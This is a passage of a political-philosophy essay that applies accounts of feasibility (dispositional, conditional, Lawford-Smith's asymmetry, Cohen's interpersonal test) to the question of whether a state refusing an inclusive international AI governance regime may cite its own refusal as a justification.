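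Southwood and Goodin use this idea in their dispositional account in *Infeasibility as a normative argument-stopper*. On this account, an outcome is feasible for an agent if and only if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried, and it is not robustly disposed not to try. An agent is robustly disposed not to try if it would keep refusing even when faced with large rewards or threats.

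They illustrate it with two pianists who never play *Chopsticks*. Alarice is a world-class performer with a pathological aversion to the piece, which she associates with a childhood trauma. She would not play it to win a Steinway, or even to stop someone from burning the one she has. Bancroft just finds it dull, and would play it for the Steinway. *Chopsticks* is therefore feasible for Bancroft but not for Alarice, even though she has more than enough skill. On the conditional account, the verdict is the same for both, because it depends only on what would happen if they tried.

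| Case | Simple-probability account | Conditional account | Dispositional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lazy father attending his daughter's match | Infeasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| A father stuck on a yacht in the Pacific attending the match | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Alarice playing *Chopsticks* | Infeasible | Feasible | Infeasible |
| Bancroft playing *Chopsticks* | Infeasible | Feasible | Feasible |

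A would like to be Alarice. If A is more like Bancroft, A can join on the dispositional account as well as the conditional one.

### What it takes to end an argument

Southwood and Goodin developed their case against people who dismiss open borders as utopian. They define open borders as a state dropping nearly all restrictions on immigration, perhaps keeping those against contagious disease and serious criminals. Even some supporters concede that open borders are infeasible. The political theorist Joseph Carens argued that justice requires them but also wrote that they are "far removed from anything feasible in the foreseeable future".

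Supporters and opponents of open borders both appeal to freedom of association, self-determination and welfare, and neither side can show that its own appeal is weightier. The charge that open borders are infeasible is attractive because, if true, it would end this debate by making those appeals irrelevant. Southwood and Goodin call such a claim a normative argument-stopper, and they set two conditions for it.

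One condition is that the claim must hold however valuable the option is. If someone cannot run 100 metres in under ten seconds, it is false that they ought to, even if ten billion people will die unless they do. Perhaps they ought to try. The other condition is that the claim must not rest on disputed values. Suppose a student borrows a signed first edition of *Middlemarch* and accidentally destroys it. The student and the owner may disagree completely about the importance of property, but they can agree it is false that the student ought to return the book.

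The dispositional account seems to meet both conditions. The father on the yacht cannot get to the match, even if only his presence would save his daughter's life. He and his daughter can agree on this without agreeing about how much the match matters. Southwood and Goodin likewise say that we would be wrong to tell Alarice that she ought to play *Chopsticks*, even if that were the only way to avert a terrorist attack.

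A wants an argument-stopper too, since it would rather not have to compare the inclusive regime with its own.

### Why high costs do not end the argument

A could argue that joining is infeasible on the cost-based account, which holds that an outcome is feasible if someone can achieve it without unacceptable costs. A could say that it would lose its technological lead by joining and that this loss is unacceptable.

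Southwood and Goodin ask what "unacceptable" means. If it means that the harms really are too great, the claim rests on disputed values. Someone who thinks open borders are important enough to justify the social disruption will deny that the disruption is unacceptable. Widespread agreement that prosperity and social cohesion matter would not settle this, since people would also have to agree that these outweigh everything on the other side. Citizens of rich countries, who find closed borders convenient, may also overestimate the harms of opening them, just as A may overestimate how much its own lead is worth.

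David Miller seems to have meant instead that a cost is unacceptable if the community generally regards it as unacceptable. Whether it does is an empirical question, so a nationalist and a cosmopolitan could agree on the answer. But on this meaning, whether the claim holds can depend on how valuable the option is. Southwood and Goodin imagine a virulently racist society that regards any immigration as intolerable. That society could still have a duty to admit some immigrants.

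A more subtle defence keeps the ordinary sense of "feasible" but changes what is supposed to be infeasible. The economist Milton Friedman said that "you can't have free immigration and a welfare state". If he was right, it is infeasible for a state to open its borders *and* keep its welfare system, but this shows only that the state has to choose. The conclusion that it should keep its borders closed requires the further premise that the welfare state matters more, which is again a disputed value judgement. A is in the same position if it says that it cannot join an inclusive regime and keep its lead. This may well be true, but it leaves open whether A's lead is worth more than a safer and fairer regime.

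### Why low likelihood does not end it either

The simple-probability account does not depend on disputed values, since people who disagree about immigration can still agree that no wealthy state is likely to open its borders soon. Carens seems to have relied on this account, because he counted an action as something people can do only if there is some chance they will do it.

But an actor can have a duty that it is unlikely to fulfil. Otherwise, anyone could escape an obligation by being unlikely enough to meet it. Southwood and Goodin, for example, think that Australia ought to stop detaining asylum-seekers offshore immediately and that most people ought to eat much less sugar, even though neither is likely to happen.

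Carens's argument is stronger than this suggests, because he was thinking about advice. He wanted to be "effective, not utopian", and it does seem pointless to recommend what the listener will certainly not do. Southwood and Goodin answer with the case of Professor Procrastinate, who has agreed to review a paper but will almost certainly never do it. A friend can sensibly tell him that he ought to write the review but that, if he won't, he should at least tell the editor. An adviser could likewise tell A that it ought to join the inclusive regime but that, if it won't, it should at least let outsiders inspect the exclusive one. The adviser can give the second piece of advice, which A might take, without withdrawing the first.

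### Three kinds of refuser

On the dispositional account, Southwood and Goodin have to show that at least some wealthy Western states would probably succeed in opening their borders if they tried, and that these states are not robustly disposed against trying.

Southwood and Goodin consider five things that can defeat a state's attempt to open its borders: the difficulty of the task, bad external circumstances, incompetence, ignorance and interference by others. States routinely pass laws, and removing immigration controls is probably easier than enforcing them. A constitution might entrench the controls, but states can usually amend their constitutions. The only constitution Southwood and Goodin knew of that was declared unamendable in its own text was John Locke's 1669 draft for Carolina. The most serious threat is interference by a state's own citizens, who might throw the government out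 and bring the controls back. Southwood and Goodin accept that open borders would be infeasible in a state where this would happen, but they see no reason to think it would happen in every state.

The remaining question is how firm the unwillingness is. They divide the people who stand in the way into pragmatic, political and principled refusers.

Pragmatic refusers object because the policy would be bad for them. A politician may refuse to support open borders because she fears she would lose her job. She would change her mind if opposing them meant losing both her job and her pension. In A, the head of an AI company who opposes the treaty because it would reduce profits is a pragmatic refuser, and large enough compensation would change his mind.

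Political refusers will not cooperate with others whose help the policy needs. Social groups that have done terrible things to each other might be unable to work together whatever they were offered. Southwood and Goodin think this is extremely rare and that even bitter enemies can usually reach an agreement if each gets a large enough reward. Two rival agencies in A that refuse to share a seat on the inspection board could probably reach an agreement this way too.

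Principled refusers are the hardest case, because they object from values they hold dear. They are also common. A survey of twenty European countries, which Southwood and Goodin cite, found that opposition to immigration had more to do with cultural and national identity than with material interests. Yet most principles yield to a strong enough incentive. Many people who would ordinarily never break an important promise would break one to avoid becoming quadriplegic. A person is immune to every incentive only if they accept a prohibition that nothing can outweigh, as some die-hard nationalists may. An official in A who opposes foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty probably also values the country's survival, and might admit the inspectors to protect it.

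This part of the argument rests more on plausible psychology than on evidence. The authors do cite a 2020 poll in which 54 per cent of people in the UK said they would support looser immigration controls for workers who could fill essential jobs during the pandemic. They fairly call it a very partial example, since letting in more nurses during an emergency is a much smaller change than opening borders.

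### Does a state have a will to test?

Alarice is one person, and we can imagine offering her a piano as an incentive, but a state is made up of ministers, legislators, generals and voters who want different things. Southwood and Goodin therefore look at the state's "core constituents", the people whose cooperation it would need. They count a state's refusal as robust if enough of these people would hold out against any reward or threat. Stemplowska treats group action in a similar way and notes that the incentive need not be the same for everyone. A general might be won over by a new fleet, for example, and a legislator by a factory in her district.

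How many unpersuadable members it takes to make a state's refusal robust depends on the state's rules. Suppose A's legislature has 100 members, a treaty needs 67 votes, and 34 members would vote against it whatever anyone offered. A's refusal is then robust, even if the other 66 would be easy to persuade. If the treaty needed only 51 votes, the same 34 could not block it, and A's refusal would not be robust, even with everyone's attitudes unchanged. Even a robust refusal may not last, because the 34 may lose their seats at the next election, or A may be able to change the voting rule.

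This treatment of states has a problem. Southwood and Goodin describe a state that tries to open its borders as one whose core constituents have already overcome their objections and united behind the policy, so of course it would succeed. The ordinary difficulties of politics, such as building a coalition and keeping it together, then affect only whether the state would try. Whether a policy is feasible for a state therefore depends almost entirely on the test of incentives, so it matters a great deal how demanding that test is.

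### Any imaginable incentive

This standard does not look very demanding. Southwood and Goodin leave open how the incentives would change, and say that a large enough change would win over pragmatic refusers by definition. Stemplowska goes further and says that the incentive need not be one that anyone could offer. If A's leaders would sign the treaty in return for immortality, they count as merely unwilling, even though nobody can give it to them. Hardly any government's refusal will be robust by this standard.

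Stemplowska discusses this objection using a fear of spiders. Suppose that she cannot normally make herself approach a spider but would do it if her child's happiness were at stake. She concludes that she could have approached it all along and did not think it worth the effort. Her reasoning draws on G. A. Cohen's distinction between difficult and costly acts. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow on a bicycle is difficult, but not very costly if you like the friend. Kissing a frog is costly because it is disgusting, but it is not difficult. An incentive changes whether an act is worth its cost without making the agent more capable. So if A needs only an incentive to join, A was capable of joining before anyone offered one.

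I find no good answer to this on A's behalf, so long as the question is what A itself can do.

 

Carey argues that imaginary incentives help us decide whom to blame, but that anyone predicting what will happen has to look at the incentives that someone can actually offer. C's planners need to predict what will happen, so they can plan only around incentives that someone can actually offer.

A's refusal can also be tested without imagining rewards for joining. A defends the exclusive regime by saying that uncontrolled AI could be catastrophic, and anyone who cares about preventing a catastrophe has an incentive to accept an option that would prevent it. If A would join the inclusive regime when that was the only way to prevent the catastrophe, its refusal is not robust. If A would still refuse, outsiders may wonder how much its concern about safety explains its preference for the exclusive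 regime.

### Refusing though the heavens fall

The dispositional account also has the opposite problem, because it seems to give more fanatical governments a better excuse for refusing. If A's leaders would agree to join for a large enough reward, joining is feasible and they may be to blame for not doing it. But if they are so fixated on supremacy that nothing would move them, joining is infeasible, and by Southwood and Goodin's own standard it is false that A ought to join.

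Stemplowska avoids part of this difficulty. Most people would presumably not commit murder for any incentive, but they could still do it. She therefore adds that an act remains feasible if the agent resists every incentive only because it regards the act as wrong. She argues that moral beliefs, unlike phobias, express who people are rather than limit what they can do. If A's leaders would never accept foreign inspectors because they believe it would be wrong, joining is infeasible for A on the dispositional account but may be feasible on Stemplowska's.

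In her later work, *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), she presents the incentive test as an alternative to Estlund's account, which she criticizes as too permissive. Estlund replies that the exception for moral beliefs is too narrow. He has no moral objection to dancing like a chicken in public, but he could refuse out of embarrassment, whatever anyone would gain by it, and still be able to do it. A state could refuse just as stubbornly out of concern for its prestige, which is not a moral conviction either.

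Stemplowska accepts a consequence of this kind in an extreme case. She would say that someone who wanted one thing more than any other state of affairs could not give it up. Estlund's view seems more plausible, at least for governments. Alarice's aversion is something that happened to her, and she might be glad to lose it. A government that ranks its lead in AI above everything else has terrible priorities, but it acts on them competently, and counting it as unable to join would treat those priorities as an affliction like Alarice's.

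The disagreement has limited practical importance, because few refusals are that extreme. The conditional and dispositional accounts both imply that joining is feasible for A unless enough of its core constituents would not respond to any incentive. A public "never" is poor evidence of that, because governments that hope for a better offer also say it.

### What the open-borders case leaves out

Southwood and Goodin had an advantage that critics of an exclusive AI regime lack. They were defending the claim that at least some wealthy states ought to open their borders, so they needed only some states whose refusal was not robust. If one state's refusal turned out to be robust, they could point to another state. The inclusive regime needs both A and B, and no other actor can replace either.

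They also treated open borders as a policy that each country could adopt by itself. One state can abolish its immigration controls even if every other state keeps its own. A can sign a treaty, change its laws and invite inspectors by itself, but it cannot create an inclusive regime while B stays out. Joining may therefore be entirely feasible for A even if A cannot bring about the regime.

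## When other actors' refusal counts as a constraint

The government of country A may call an inclusive AI regime infeasible because A does not want one or because B does not. Lawford-Smith treats other people's motivation, but not the agent's own, as a soft constraint on the agent's success. She would therefore count B's reluctance, but not A's, when judging whether the regime is feasible for A.

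Her example is emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving the country, because he only has to decide to do it. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, even if it offers visas, housing and flights, because they cannot leave until Kim lets them, and he won't do that any time soon.

Lawford-Smith does not count an agent's own lack of motivation as a constraint because she does not want to let people "off the moral hook". If Kim ought to lift the restrictions, he still ought to even if he doesn't want to. Australia's excuse is different because Australia cannot decide what Kim will do.

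This asymmetry helps us choose which facts to hold fixed, a problem the multivocal account left open. Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, asks whether proportional representation is feasible in the UK. Nothing deep about British people prevents it, but the present voting system tends to give most seats to the big parties, which have no interest in changing it. So the answer depends on whether we hold the parties' interests fixed. On Lawford-Smith's view, whether we should do so depends on whose options we are discussing. The big parties' reluctance should count as an obstacle for a small party, but not for the big parties themselves.

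### One treaty, four answers

Some made-up figures show how much the choice of agent can matter. Suppose that every state except A and B is willing, and that the inclusive regime would have a 90 per cent chance of working if A and B both did all they could to set it up. If A did all it could, there would be a 30 per cent chance of B coming round, and if B did all it could, a 20 per cent chance of A coming round. C's best diplomatic campaign would have a 2 per cent chance of winning over both.

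| Whose options | Chance that the others come round | Scalar feasibility of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | They need nobody else | 90% |
| A | 30% | 27% |
| B | 20% | 18% |
| C | 2% | 1.8% |

The same treaty is highly feasible for A and B together and barely feasible for C. A could fairly point out that its figure is also low, but almost entirely because of B's reluctance. If A also counted its own determination never to try, the figure would fall to zero. Lawford-Smith's formula prevents this by assuming A takes its best action.

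How A estimates B's reluctance also matters, because B may be refusing partly because A is. The 30 per cent is the chance that B would agree if A made a sincere offer, and A cannot infer this from B's behaviour while A is denouncing the idea. Even five years of B rejecting every proposal would be weak evidence about what B would do if A changed its mind.

Lawford-Smith says it would be foolish to rely on someone we cannot communicate with or influence and have no reason to expect to act, but C can at least talk to A and B. In another paper, *Non-ideal accessibility* (2012), she proposes that people are obliged to bring something about only if their chance of success is above a threshold, which should be lower when more is at stake. Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of finishing a marathon if she tries. If her colleagues will give $1,000 to charity when she finishes, the threshold might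 be 80 per cent, and she has no obligation to run. If a kidnapper will kill her four closest friends unless she finishes, it might be 20 per cent, and she has to run. C's 1.8 per cent chance of success would meet only a very low threshold, but C may still be obliged to campaign if the alternative is a serious risk of catastrophe.

### Rubber walls

In *Making sense of feasibility constraints*, Zuolo (2024) objects that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, as well as Wiens, describe constraints as an outside observer would. Zuolo thinks this is little help to someone who has to act, and that we should describe constraints from the agent's own perspective. He distinguishes four kinds: Barriers are things that the laws of nature make impossible, Limitations are shortages of resources, Boundaries are limits on the agent's abilities, and Rubber Walls are other people's unwillingness.

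The distinction matters because different constraints call for different responses. C should abandon an inspection method that would violate the laws of physics. If it has too little money, it can save or borrow, and if its inspectors lack a skill, it can train them. None of these responses would help with A and B's refusal. The name "Rubber Wall" suggests an obstacle that gives a little under pressure and may then spring back, so C would have to keep pressing A and B.

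When A's ministers list the constraints they face, they may include B's refusal, but it would be odd for them to include their own. Zuolo's approach therefore fits well with Lawford-Smith's asymmetry. The approach is less useful for judging A and B than for advising them, because a judge still has to decide whose perspective to take.

### Can A and B do anything together?

The table treats A and B together as one agent. Lawford-Smith might not allow this, because A and B lack the common decision procedure that makes the fruit-pickers' union an agent. If one picker in an unconnected set is willing to pick with others and the rest are not, Lawford-Smith does not count the harvest as feasible, even if the set is as numerous and skilled as the union. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, also argues that assigning obligations to uncoordinated groups is a mistake, and that it does not help individuals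 work out what morality requires of them when they can achieve some good only with others.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins calls groups with a common procedure for making decisions collectives, and a review of her book *Group Duties* gives nation states as an example. But A and B together are at best what she calls a coalition, whose members share a goal and an interest in working together but have no such procedure. Everyone in the world who wants to reduce greenhouse gas emissions might be a coalition.

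This gives A and B a convenient defence, since each can point to the other's refusal. If "A and B" is not an agent, then the regime is not highly feasible for anyone.

Stemplowska's account of collective feasibility does not require a common decision procedure, although she is also wary of crediting crowds with abilities. She asks us to imagine everyone on the planet who can touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. If everyone tried, they would almost certainly succeed, so on the conditional account this is feasible, and more feasible than a football team carrying out a plan to score. Stemplowska finds this absurd, because billions of people have no way of finding out by Tuesday that they are meant to touch their noses, which makes it practically impossible without massive coordination.

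She therefore adds a condition about knowledge. A collective action is feasible if some set of incentives would make the people involved likely to do their parts, and if each of them can know their part without learning it from the offer of the incentive. By this standard, she thinks eliminating child prostitution may be feasible, though some people's motives make it extremely unlikely. Customers, police officers and child-protection workers could each know what to do without belonging to one organisation.

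A and B easily meet the knowledge condition. Their governments know what an inclusive treaty would require of them, and they can ask each other about anything unclear. If each would also respond to some incentive, the regime is feasible for them together.

### Two surgeons go golfing

It is still unclear who is at fault when two actors each refuse and can each point to the other's refusal. Stemplowska discusses a case of Estlund's in which a patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonising. Each surgeon is going golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut, because Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has no reason to turn up, because there will be no wound. Neither seems to have acted wrongly, yet the patient dies needlessly.

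Stemplowska thinks that if the surgeons cannot communicate and each has good reason to expect the other to be away, saving the patient is not feasible and neither does wrong by staying away, although we could condemn them for being pleased about it. She compares them to two people in separate rooms who can save a life only if both press the same one of 1,000 numbered buttons. If they cannot confer, they would need extraordinary luck. But she thinks it would be wrong for Slice to go golfing if Slice had a way of getting Patch to the hospital.

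A and B are like surgeons who can phone each other. A can ask B whether it would join if A did, or sign a treaty that takes effect only if B signs too. A would lose little if B turned down such an offer. If A will not make even that offer, it can hardly claim that B's refusal keeps it out.

The defence is even weaker once the exclusive regime exists. To run it, A and B would need a shared way of making decisions, perhaps a council, and this would make them much more like the union than like unconnected pickers. Lawford-Smith observes that any existing collective can take on new members. Since A and B would already be acting together to exclude C, they could hardly claim to be unable to act together to admit it.

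### Professor Procrastinate

So far, only other agents' unwillingness has counted as a constraint, not an agent's own. But an agent's own future conduct can look much like someone else's. People know they will eat the biscuits if they buy them, and they plan around it. Should a state likewise take its own future failings into account when it decides what it ought to do?

Philosophers first discussed this question using the case of Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to Holly Goldman (now Holly M. Smith). Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student will get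 mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If the professor accepts but never writes the review, the student will get no job. The professor could accept and write the review, but would in fact accept and not write it.

Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to the professor. They agree about what the professor can do but disagree about whether the predictable failure matters.

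A version of the case applies to A. Suppose A could join the inclusive regime and comply, openly stay out, or join and then cheat. Complying would be best. Cheating would be worst, because other states would have relaxed their own precautions, trusting A to comply. If A would cheat after joining, an actualist concludes that A ought to stay out, while a possibilist concludes that it ought to join.

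The possibilist tells A to take a step that will lead to the worst outcome. The actualist lets A avoid an obligation by being dishonest, and faces a worse problem in other cases. If a murderer could easily kill nobody, but will in fact kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, the actualist must say that he ought to kill one today.

Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, accepted both pieces of advice. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they say that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He cannot do both, but he can still do everything he ought, because if he said yes and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it after saying yes, and that reason for saying no would disappear. The first verdict comes from a set of options that includes only his reply, and the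 second from a set that also includes what he does afterwards. They say that which set is right "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to", as quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009).

### What a present refusal cannot do

Actualism may not help A, even though A will not join and actualists care about what agents will actually do. The professor's failure comes later, while A is refusing now. Goldman showed why this timing matters with the case of Jones, who is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Jones is about to change lanes, which is illegal, and is not going to accelerate. It would be best if Jones neither changed lanes nor accelerated. Since Jones will not accelerate, it seems Jones should not change lanes. Since Jones will change lanes, it seems Jones should accelerate, to disrupt the traffic less. But if Jones followed both pieces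 of advice, the car would hit the truck.

Goldman concluded that when we decide what someone ought to do now, we should not treat what they are freely doing now as fixed. An actualist who accepts this must reject the argument that A's ministers have no duty to join because they are now refusing to. The ministers can cite only a forecast that A would break the treaty later, and they would have to explain why they could not prevent the breach.

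A government can sometimes treat its own country's future unwillingness as a constraint. A's present government might sign in good faith and then lose the next election to a party that has promised to tear up the treaty. It cannot decide what its successor will do, just as it cannot decide what B will do. It could make withdrawal harder, for example by writing the treaty's rules into domestic law, but some risk would remain. Their successors' unwillingness is therefore a soft constraint, for today's ministers, on whether the treaty lasts. This gives them a reason to design the treaty carefully, and perhaps even to refuse a version that would collapse dangerously when A left. It does not give ministers who simply prefer to stay out an excuse for doing so.

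### Do this; if you will not, at least do that

Southwood and Goodin advise Professor Procrastinate to write the review or at least tell the editor, which covers only the best and second-best options. Lawford-Smith thinks moral philosophy should also rank the remaining options, down to the worst. For example, countries ought to leave the remaining oil in the ground, but if they won't, they ought to turn it into plastics or other lasting materials instead of burning it.

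Such advice can be contradictory if it is worded carelessly. Suppose Peter ought to give 10 per cent of his salary to charity. If we add "if he won't give 10 per cent, he ought to give 9" and he won't, we seem to be telling him both to give 10 and to give only 9. Lawford-Smith prefers to say that if the *most* he will give is 9 per cent, he ought to give 9. This avoids a further contradiction, because it does not also imply that a man who will give 9 per cent ought to give 8. To reconcile the 10 with the 9, she suggests distinguishing what ideally ought to happen from what someone ought to do given their limits.

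Possibilists can accept paired advice by treating the second half as a conditional obligation. A's obligation to join the inclusive regime is unconditional, while its obligation to let inspectors into an exclusive one applies only given that it won't join. The actualist's concern for what will actually happen affects only this second obligation. Timmerman, who defends a view called hybridism with Cohen, similarly allows for a practical "ought" that takes people's failings into account. In this sense, someone sometimes ought to do a wrong act now to prevent herself from doing something even worse later, though the act is still wrong.

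In practice, an adviser might mention only the fallback. The possibilist Fred Feldman imagines a contrary child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. C's diplomats might likewise find that A's ministers walk out whenever anyone mentions the inclusive regime, and so decide to talk only about inspectors. This tactical decision would not show that A has no duty to join.

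A partial version of the best option is not always the next best, and it can be worse than doing nothing, as with surgery without stitching. If A and B will not accept inspections, a treaty that keeps everything else might give other states false confidence and leave them less safe than before. Anyone proposing the fallback has to check that it would be an improvement by itself.

### Escaping an obligation by being unreliable

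Suppose C and its allies give up on A and build a smaller inspection scheme that works without it. A no longer has a duty to take part, because nobody needs it to. A seems to have escaped an obligation by being a state that nobody trusts.

Lawford-Smith concedes part of this. If I strongly believe that you won't do your part in a joint project, I will arrange for it to succeed without you, and you are then "off the hook" for taking part. But she adds that you may be to blame for being so unreliable and may therefore have secondary duties, which she does not specify. A might owe C's group some of the extra cost of doing without A, and should at least not sabotage the scheme. Taking part may also remain feasible for A, since feasibility depends on whether A would succeed if it tried. Only A's partners have reason to count its unreliability as a constraint.

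In *Non-ideal accessibility*, however, Lawford-Smith is less strict about this asymmetry. She imagines that the procrastinating professor has an assistant, who turns down a request for a book review because the professor never finishes them. If the professor turned it down for the same reason, moral philosophers would accuse him of making excuses. Lawford-Smith finds this odd and thinks both should be able to use the same information.

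On Lawford-Smith's account, A cannot use its own record of rejecting treaties as an excuse, because past failures count only if the agent was really trying. Someone who drops litter because they can't be bothered to find a bin has not tried and failed to stop littering. Similarly, a state might have an excuse for not promising to control its AI companies if its regulators had repeatedly tried and failed to control them, but not if it had never tried. She says the same about the Copenhagen climate meeting, where China and the United States decided not to cooperate on cutting emissions. Their decision did not make cooperation inaccessible, so they still ought to have cooperated. She worries that her account cannot also explain what they should do if they don't cooperate, such as not claiming credit for other countries' cuts. A conditional obligation can cover this without excusing their refusal,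 since it applies only if they refuse and leaves their duty to cooperate in place.

The philosopher Michael McKinsey's theory of levels of obligation offers another answer to the worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with Ben, who has three buttons that kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses none, nobody dies. If he presses the one that kills three, he violates three obligations: to press nothing, failing that to kill only one, and failing that to kill only two. Similarly, A violates one obligation by refusing the inclusive regime and another if it also refuses outside inspectors, so a state that behaves worse violates more obligations.

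An agent's unreliability can even create obligations for it. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He could give his spare money to charity tomorrow either way, but he will do so only if he reads Singer. Possibilists say he may play video games, since he could still give afterwards, while actualists say he ought to read. By the actualist's reasoning, if A would keep a treaty only with inspectors permanently stationed in its laboratories, it ought to let them in, even though a more trustworthy state would not need them.

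## Whether a refusing state may appeal to its own refusal

A's refusal can make an inclusive regime very unlikely, and C's planners are right to take this into account. But when A tells C that the exclusive regime deserves support because nothing better is available, A is using its own refusal to justify the regime. A's prediction that it will refuse may be correct even if A is not entitled to use it as a justification.

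### The kidnapper's argument

Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, discusses a simple argument for paying a ransom:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will return the child only if the parents pay.
3. So the parents should pay.

A friend of the family could make this argument, and it would often be good advice, although paying might encourage other kidnappers. The kidnapper could make the same argument to the parents, and its premises would be just as true, but he would disgrace himself because he is the one who makes the second premise true. We can ask the friend for evidence that the kidnapper means what he says, but we can also ask the kidnapper to justify meaning it, which he can't do.

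Cohen's argument was mainly about taxes. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders said that talented people would produce more at the lower rate and that this would help the poor. Cohen disputes neither claim. He imagines rich people making this argument to a poor person, who asks why they would work less at 60 per cent when they would still be much better off than the poor. The rich cannot answer that the poor need them to be paid more, because this is true only as long as the rich refuse to work as hard for less.

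This is an example of what Cohen calls the interpersonal test, which asks whether an argument could still justify a policy if any member of society gave it to any other. An argument that relies on how certain people will behave fails the test if those people cannot justify behaving that way. The argument's failure does not show that the policy is a mistake, so the parents may still be right to pay.

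### What A would have to say to C

A's argument to C has three premises, and A has some control over two of them.

| Premise | What makes it true | Could A change this? |
|---|---|---|
| States should support the safest AI regime available | A moral principle | No |
| The exclusive regime is safer than no agreement | The technology, and how states would behave without an agreement | Partly |
| The inclusive regime and the halt are unavailable | A's and B's refusals | A could end its own refusal |

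The conclusion is that C should support the exclusive regime. A neutral state could give C this argument without embarrassment. If C complained that A was being unreasonable, the neutral state could agree and add that it has no control over A, but A cannot say this about its own conduct.

A also partly controls whether the second premise is true, because much of the danger without an agreement would come from A's own race with B. Cohen gives a similar example from 1991, when Lithuania was seeking independence from the Soviet Union. The generals in Moscow might have told the Lithuanians to give up because the army would otherwise intervene and cause widespread bloodshed. The Lithuanians could have replied that they would persist whatever the army did, so the generals should avoid bloodshed by staying out. C could similarly announce that it will never accept an exclusive regime and will develop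 frontier AI in secret if A and B exclude it. If refusing an option is enough to rule it out, C's announcement rules out the exclusive regime. A might answer that it can force C to comply, but then A's argument depends on its greater power.

A's position is also somewhat inconsistent, because the more sincerely it believes that states should support the safest regime, the less willing it should be to block a safer one. Cohen compares this kind of inconsistency to that of the kidnappers in the film *Ruthless People*, who are outraged that a husband won't pay for his wife's release. A could avoid the inconsistency by saying only that C should support whatever makes C safer, but it would still have to justify its refusal.

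If state B will not join an alternative to the exclusive regime, state A can say that changing its own mind would achieve nothing. A member of a large band of kidnappers could say the same, since the others would keep the child without him. Cohen replies that a kidnapper who tells the parents "giving us the money is the only way" cannot justify this by pointing out that he is dispensable. Similarly, if A defends the exclusive regime by saying "we will not accept anything else", it has to answer for its own part in that refusal.

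A may be tempted to describe its refusal as if it were a fact outside its control. Cohen notices that British academics who argue for higher pay tend to say "Academics will go abroad", not "We'll go abroad". A's ministers can likewise say that the great powers will not accept an inclusive regime and that everyone must be realistic.

### Does A owe C a justification?

Cohen's test shows whether people can justify a policy to each other, but he does not argue here that everyone owes everyone else such a justification. People disagree about whether rich countries owe one to poor countries. In the 1960s, British governments adjusted their economic policies to placate foreign bankers without expecting the bankers to justify themselves. A could likewise tell C to treat A as a powerful outsider whose behaviour C has to plan around.

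A can give this answer, but doing so undermines A's claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the moral reasons states have to support a legitimate institution can preserve their support when their interests change or threats stop working. If A will not discuss whether its conduct is justified, it can still offer C rewards or threaten it, but it is poorly placed to tell C that C has a moral duty to cooperate.

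A might reply that C has a moral reason to support the regime anyway, because the regime reduces the risk of a catastrophe. That may be so. The parents also have a strong moral reason to pay the ransom, but this does not give the kidnapper a right to the money. C may likewise have good reason not to disrupt the exclusive regime, even if A has no right to rule over C. (A need not be as bad as a kidnapper for this to hold, just as Cohen does not claim that the rich are.)

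C's refusal to cooperate is not always irrational. Cohen points out that low-paid workers sometimes stay on strike for longer than makes financial sense, because they care about their self-respect and do not want to collaborate with something unfair. But a strike mostly hurts the strikers themselves. If C's defiance made a catastrophe more likely, people in many other countries would share the risk, so C would need a stronger reason than self-respect.

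### From vetoing an institution to vetoing an alternative

Buchanan and Keohane deny that an institution needs every state's consent to be legitimate. A claims a different veto from the one they reject, since it argues that its refusal prevents an alternative from counting against an institution that A helps to run. Some of Buchanan and Keohane's reasons apply to this veto too.

If A violates its own citizens' rights, even its consent could not make an institution legitimate, so it is hard to see why its refusal should carry moral weight in the comparison. A democratic A has a stronger claim to be heard, but its refusal does not always count. Buchanan and Keohane say that if a democracy waging an unjust war opposed an institution that would restrain it, its opposition would hardly make the institution illegitimate. A's objection to being restrained would be similar if its development of frontier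 AI wrongly endangered other countries. That condition would be hard to establish, because states disagree far more about which AI projects are wrong than about whether aggressive war is wrong.

A veto over alternatives would also have a serious drawback, as a veto over institutions does. If A and B could exclude alternatives by refusing them, an institution they ran would pass the comparative-benefit test whenever every better arrangement needed their cooperation and they refused to give it.

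The best argument for requiring every state's consent is that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states are a majority in multilateral institutions, and that strong states generally threaten weak ones more by acting outside these institutions than by dominating the institutions themselves. But even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't help A, because a rule requiring consent gives C a veto too. The only states with a veto over alternatives are those whose absence would make the alternative fail, and these are mostly strong states.

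The comparison is limited, however, because only one of the two questions is moral. We can deny on moral grounds that a tyranny's refusal makes an institution illegitimate, but whether an inclusive regime would work without A is a factual question that no moral principle can settle. Buchanan and Keohane's reasons therefore show only that A should not gain a moral advantage from making the inclusive regime unlikely, not that the regime is likely. Counting that regime as an alternative would not override A's right to consent, because C wants to compare the exclusive regime with an inclusive one that A has agreed to join.

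### Fear of cheating

So far A has had no good reason to refuse. But A may fear that another member would secretly build a dangerous system while A followed the rules. The invented case assumed that inspections would work, but real ones might not.

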